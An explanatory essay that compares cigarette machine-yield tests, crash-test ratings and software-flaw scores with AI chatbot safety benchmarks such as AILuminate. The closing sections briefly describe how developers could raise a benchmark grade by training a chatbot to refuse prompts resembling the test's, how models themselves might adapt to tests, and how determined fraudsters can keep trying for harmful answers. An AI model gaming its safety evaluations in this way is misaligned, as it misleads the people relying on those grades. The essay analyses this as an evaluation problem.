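Marlboro Lights were 23% ventilated, so a smoker used to 35-millilitre puffs needed 45-millilitre puffs to get as much smoke as from an unventilated cigarette. That is only slightly more than the average puff in 32 studies, which was 43 millilitres. Smokers in those studies also puffed about every 34 seconds, rather than once a minute. Carlton, one of the lowest-tar brands, was 83% ventilated and would have required impractical 206-millilitre puffs. But smokers could cover the ventilation holes with their lips or fingers,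 often without knowing the holes were there. In one experiment, covering them with the lips more than tripled smokers' exposure to carbon monoxide from Carlton.

Because tar and nicotine come in a fairly fixed ratio when people smoke, those who kept up their nicotine also kept up their tar. The National Cancer Institute cites a survey of 2,031 English smokers by Jarvis and colleagues, who used saliva samples to estimate how much nicotine people took in from each cigarette:

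| Nicotine yield of the brand | Average yield on the machine | Estimated intake per cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 mg | 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg |
| 0.4 to 0.75 mg | 0.57 mg | 1.22 mg |
| Above 0.75 mg | 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg |

In machine tests, the highest-yield group of cigarettes produced 6.5 times as much nicotine as the lowest-yield group, but their smokers took in only 12% more than smokers of the lowest-yield group. Even that difference may not be due to the cigarettes, because the low-yield group included more occasional smokers.

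Smokers also compensated in experiments, though not always completely. Frost and colleagues moved smokers to brands with about half the yield of their usual ones. Over six months, a blood marker of nicotine fell by 11% in those who switched at once and 6% in those who switched gradually. The researchers estimated that smokers had made up for 79% of the reduction in yield. The National Cancer Institute concludes that compensation for nicotine appears to be complete among people who switch by choice.

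### How companies designed cigarettes for the test

The companies knew about compensation and designed cigarettes that made it easy. In their documents, they called such cigarettes "elastic", meaning that they give a low reading on the machine but can deliver much more to a person. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, for example, compared otherwise similar cigarettes ventilated by holes or slots. Both yielded 0.11 milligrams of nicotine under the standard test. With 50-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds, the yield rose to 0.53 milligrams with holes and 0.67 with slots. This difference between the designs did not appear with another blend of tobacco.

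Other designs would have made compensation harder. A scientist at British American Tobacco explained in a 1978 memo that if a cigarette had porous paper and no holes in the filter, puffing harder would deliver less smoke. The scientist described the opposite design, with holes in the filter, as a "marketing opportunity".

A Philip Morris study in 1975 found that regular Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke when they smoked Marlboro Lights. Two years later, British American Tobacco asked in a company document whether it should "'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables" (published rankings of brands by yield). Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette had a filter with plastic channels that smokers could easily block or crush. Competitors complained to the FTC that Barclay tested at 1 milligram of tar but delivered much more, and the courts agreed that the standard test could not measure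 its yield accurately.

### Why early studies of disease were misleading

Nicotine measurements show what smokers took in, but the label mattered because of cancer. The evidence on cancer at first favoured low-tar cigarettes. Studies from the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands, and researchers repeated the finding in several populations.

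If low-tar cigarettes had caused the difference, lung cancer should have declined as these cigarettes took over the market. But lung cancer deaths kept rising among white American men until 1990, and were still rising among women in 2001. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Participants in the second smoked brands with far lower tar yields, yet smoking carried a higher risk of lung cancer than in the first, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had smoked.

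The National Cancer Institute suggests two explanations for the conflict. First, people who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, so they may also have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Second, many studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, but some smokers increased that number when they switched. If someone goes from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 30 light ones with no change in risk, a study that compares them with people who smoke 30 regular cigarettes will wrongly find that the light brand is safer.

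Anyone who checks an AI risk label against real outcomes could make the same mistake. Companies that buy the best-rated chatbot may also employ more moderators, which would reduce their losses and make the rating look more predictive than it is.

### Withdrawing the test and the words

The FTC was slow to act on these problems. In 1994 it asked for an expert conference on the test, and in 1997 it proposed changes. Cigarette companies argued for keeping the test unchanged, while health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. The FTC withdrew its guidance only in November 2008, 42 years after issuing it. It explained in the Federal Register that the yields no longer helped smokers make informed decisions and were likely to mislead those who expected proportionately less tar from a lower-rated brand. Advertisements that cited the "FTC method" also undermined the agency's warnings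 not to trust the numbers.

Of the 36 comments on the proposal, 27 supported it and seven opposed it. The opponents, who included the four major US cigarette makers, said that a uniform test served the public, that consumers would have no other way to compare yields, and that companies might start competing with figures from different methods. Some of these arguments would be reasonable in another setting, but a uniform test is useful only if it ranks products correctly on something that matters to the buyer, and this test didn't.

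Three of the companies suggested adding disclosures instead, and one proposed the wording "results may vary". The FTC did not consider this adequate. Real intake was consistently higher than the test result, and the gap was largest for the brands that scored best, whereas "results may vary" suggests random variation around a roughly correct figure. The FTC's decision is relevant to AI benchmarks because their publishers also rely on disclaimers.

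Cigarette makers kept using words such as "light", "low" and "mild" after the guidance ended. The FDA, the US agency that now regulates tobacco, explains in *Light, Low, Mild or Similar Descriptors* that the terms mislead people into thinking a product causes fewer health problems, and that switching to light cigarettes may reduce smokers' motivation to quit. Congress restricted the words in 2009, and according to the FDA's *‘Light’ Tobacco Products Pose Heavy Health Risks* (2010), manufacturers had until 22 June 2010 to stop using them. A company can use them only if the FDA issues an order allowing it.

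By then the words had left some smokers with lasting false beliefs. In *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, a survey of 678 US smokers in 2009, 20% still believed that light cigarettes were less harmful and 24% believed that people who smoked them took in less tar. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, complained to the FDA that Philip Morris had given retailers a guide matching the terms "light" and "low" to new pack colours. The systematic review *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’* covers two studies of smokers' beliefs before and after national bans on such words. False beliefs became less common in both studies, but in one they later returned to their earlier level.

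The way light cigarettes feel may sustain the belief that they are less harmful. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* reports on a survey of 1,753 smokers in South Korea, a quarter of whom held this belief. The odds of holding it were about 45 times as high among those who found light cigarettes smoother on the throat and chest. Filter holes produce that smoothness by mixing air into the smoke, so the cigarettes still feel smoother after the label changes.

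### Cars: ratings that predict deaths

Crash-test ratings are the most successful of the three precedents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, crashes cars into a barrier that covers 40% of the front on the driver's side. It uses measurements from a dummy and the car's structure to rate each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Euro NCAP, the European programme, awards up to five stars. Both ratings are quality labels that describe how well a car protects people in a crash, not how likely it is to crash.

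*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared the IIHS ratings with deaths on US roads. When a car rated good and a car of similar type rated poor collided head-on, the odds that the driver died were about 74% lower in the car rated good. The benefit was clear, but the confidence interval of 28% to 91% left its size uncertain. Across all two-vehicle crashes between rated cars, the estimated reduction was only 34% and could have been due to chance.

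The middle ratings were less informative. IIHS reports that drivers of acceptable or marginal cars were about 45% less likely to die than drivers of the poor cars they hit. But when Farmer counted deaths per registered vehicle, the rates for acceptable and marginal cars did not always fall between those for good and poor cars. These rates also reflect who drives a car, how far and how fast, which the test doesn't measure.

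In Europe, ratings predicted severe injuries better than minor ones. Lie and Tingvall, in *How do Euro NCAP results correlate with real-life injury risks*, found that cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of severe or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, estimated that each extra star reduced the risk of a severe or fatal injury by 12%. If that applies equally to every star, three more stars would reduce the risk by about 32%. In later Swedish data on newer cars, five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than two-star cars, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury and a 68% lower risk of death, though the last figure was uncertain by about 32 percentage points either way.

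Not every comparison has found a link. One study compared Euro NCAP scores for parts of the body with drivers' injuries and found no significant relationship between the scores and death or severe injury, but its margins of error were too wide to rule out a large effect.

The ratings did not cover minor neck injuries such as whiplash. When Lie and colleagues excluded these injuries from their comparison with real crashes, they found a stronger correlation between the ratings and serious consequences. In 2009 Euro NCAP added tests for rear-end crashes, a common cause of whiplash.

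### Why a five-star small car can be more dangerous

A frontal rating is a poor basis for comparing cars of very different weights. When a car hits a fixed barrier, its change in speed depends on how fast it was going, whatever it weighs. When two cars collide head-on and don't bounce apart, the first car's change in speed is

Δv₁ = v × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

Here *v* is the cars' closing speed, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses. If a 1,200-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram car collide at a closing speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the lighter car's velocity changes by 62.5 kilometres an hour and the heavier car's by 37.5. The people in the lighter car therefore face a much more violent crash, even if both cars have five-star ratings.

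Researchers have to remove this effect before they can judge the ratings. NHTSA (1994), the US road safety agency, found a significant correlation between its own crash-test results and deaths of belted drivers in head-on collisions. It adjusted for car weight and driver age and sex, which strongly affected the raw death rates. The adjustment is right for finding out whether the test measures protection, but a buyer choosing between a small car and a large one faces the unadjusted risk.

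Car makers adapt to crash tests, as cigarette companies adapted to the smoking machine, but the changes mostly protect people in real crashes too. A stronger passenger compartment works the same way on the road as in the laboratory. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes an IIHS study of belted people seriously injured in frontal crashes. Only 6% had been in a full-width impact like the one in the US government's test, and none of those people died. The magazine credits the test with improving car designs.

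Most new cars now do well on the older crash test, which makes it less useful for choosing between them. IIHS responded with a harder test in which a smaller part of the car's front hits the barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely. The top two grades were almost the same, so even a well-validated label can draw a boundary between products that differ little in risk.

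### Software flaws: severity mistaken for risk

Software companies and security teams need to decide which of many thousands of known flaws to fix first. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". A formula calculates the score from an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions, rather than from a physical test. The questions cover how an attacker could use the flaw and what damage it would allow.

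In version 3.1, the basic score for most flaws is the sum of a score for impact and a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit, rounded up and capped at 10. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a program, without a password or any action by a user, gets 5.9 for impact and 3.9 for ease, for a total of 9.8. If the attacker had to be physically at the machine, ease would fall to 0.9 and the total to 6.8, or "medium". Neither score depends on whether any attacker is interested in the flaw, or on whether the program runs a hospital or a test server.

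FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, says in its guidance that CVSS measures the severity of a software flaw, not its risk, and that nobody should use the basic score alone to assess risk. Users can adjust the score for current threats and their own systems, but published scores usually omit these adjustments.

Many organisations have used the basic score to set priorities anyway. Under the payment card industry's security rules, a company generally fails an external scan if it has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Such rules are appealing because they are easy to apply and audit, but they also require staff to fix severe flaws that nobody is attacking.

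In 2014, the security researchers Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared the CVSS scores of software flaws with actual attacks. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than picking flaws at random. Later figures show that this may be too harsh, but the score was never designed to predict attacks.

### Adding a probability that people can check

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model learns from records of past attacks, using information such as the type of flaw, the software's maker and whether someone has published attack code. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

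Unlike a severity score, this probability can turn out to be wrong. If the model gives 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each, we would expect attackers to exploit about 50 of them within the month. If they exploit 200, the model's estimates are too low, and its developers can correct them.

FIRST compared two rules for choosing what to fix, using about 139,000 flaws. Attackers used about 3,900 of these, or 2.8%, in October 2023.

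| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws caught | Share of fixes that concerned an attacked flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix if CVSS is 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Fix if EPSS is 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

Fixing a random 57% of flaws would catch about 57% of those under attack, so the severity rule does better than chance. But under that rule, 24 out of 25 fixes would be for flaws that nobody attacked that month. The EPSS rule requires about a twentieth as many fixes but misses more than a third of the attacked flaws. A company with time to fix more could lower the 10% threshold. These figures predate AI models that can turn known flaws into working attacks. Such models may change which flaws attackers use and how soon.

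EPSS alone doesn't measure risk either, because it estimates the chance that someone, somewhere, will attack a flaw, not the chance that a particular company will be harmed. Its attack records come from sensors that can miss attacks, and it covers only published flaws. To calculate its expected loss, a company also has to estimate how much it would lose in an attack. It can't multiply the EPSS probability by the flaw's CVSS score instead, because a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the damage of a score of 4.

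CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, gives separate names to scores that account for threats, local conditions or both, so readers can tell when they are looking at the basic score alone. In 2021 CISA began listing flaws that attackers were known to be using, and told federal agencies to fix them by set dates.

### Are AI benchmarks more like crash tests or smoking machines?

Vidgen and colleagues compared MLCommons' AILuminate grades to star ratings for cars. The comparison fits one purpose of the grades well, which is to get developers to compete on safety. According to Lie and colleagues, Euro NCAP, which awards the stars, was likewise meant to encourage good design, not to predict what happens in real crashes. Researchers needed separate studies of real crashes to show that the stars also predict injuries, and nobody has done equivalent studies for AILuminate's grades.

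| | Are conditions in use like those in the test? | Who adapts to the test or the product? | What outcome data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette yields | No: people puff harder and cover the holes | Smokers and manufacturers, in ways that defeat the test | Nicotine in blood and saliva; decades of cancer deaths |
| Crash ratings | Largely, for the types of crash tested | Manufacturers, mostly in ways that also help on the road | Police and insurance records of many crashes |
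| CVSS | There is no trial; conditions differ between organisations | Attackers, who choose which flaws to use | Thousands of attacked flaws a month |
| Chatbot safety benchmarks | Often not: users can keep trying, and products change | Users, developers and possibly the models themselves | Some conversation logs; few records of resulting harm |

A crash test stays relevant for years because a car keeps the same structure after it leaves the factory, but a developer can change a chatbot's model, filters or tools overnight. AILuminate also tests only one response to each prompt, which is as artificial as the smoking machine's one puff a minute.

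Developers could raise a chatbot's grade by training it to recognise fraud in any wording, much as car makers strengthened passenger compartments. They could get the same grade by training it to refuse prompts that resemble the benchmark's, much as cigarette companies put holes in filters where the testing machine wouldn't cover them. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret, which makes the second strategy harder but doesn't rule it out.

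For common harms such as fraud, AI companies and their customers could eventually collect enough data for a system like EPSS. It would estimate the chance that people will misuse a given weakness within a month, and the developers could check the estimate against logs. That would not work for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide enough data.

How well the car comparison holds also depends on what users want. Drivers don't want to be hurt in a crash, so they have no reason to defeat the protection that the test measures. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about medicines doesn't want a dangerous answer. But a fraudster wants the answers that the benchmark counts as failures, and will work to get them, as smokers did with nicotine. AILuminate's overall grade combines both kinds of hazard, so it could be a fair guide to the answers that patients get without indicating much about what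 a determined fraudster can get.
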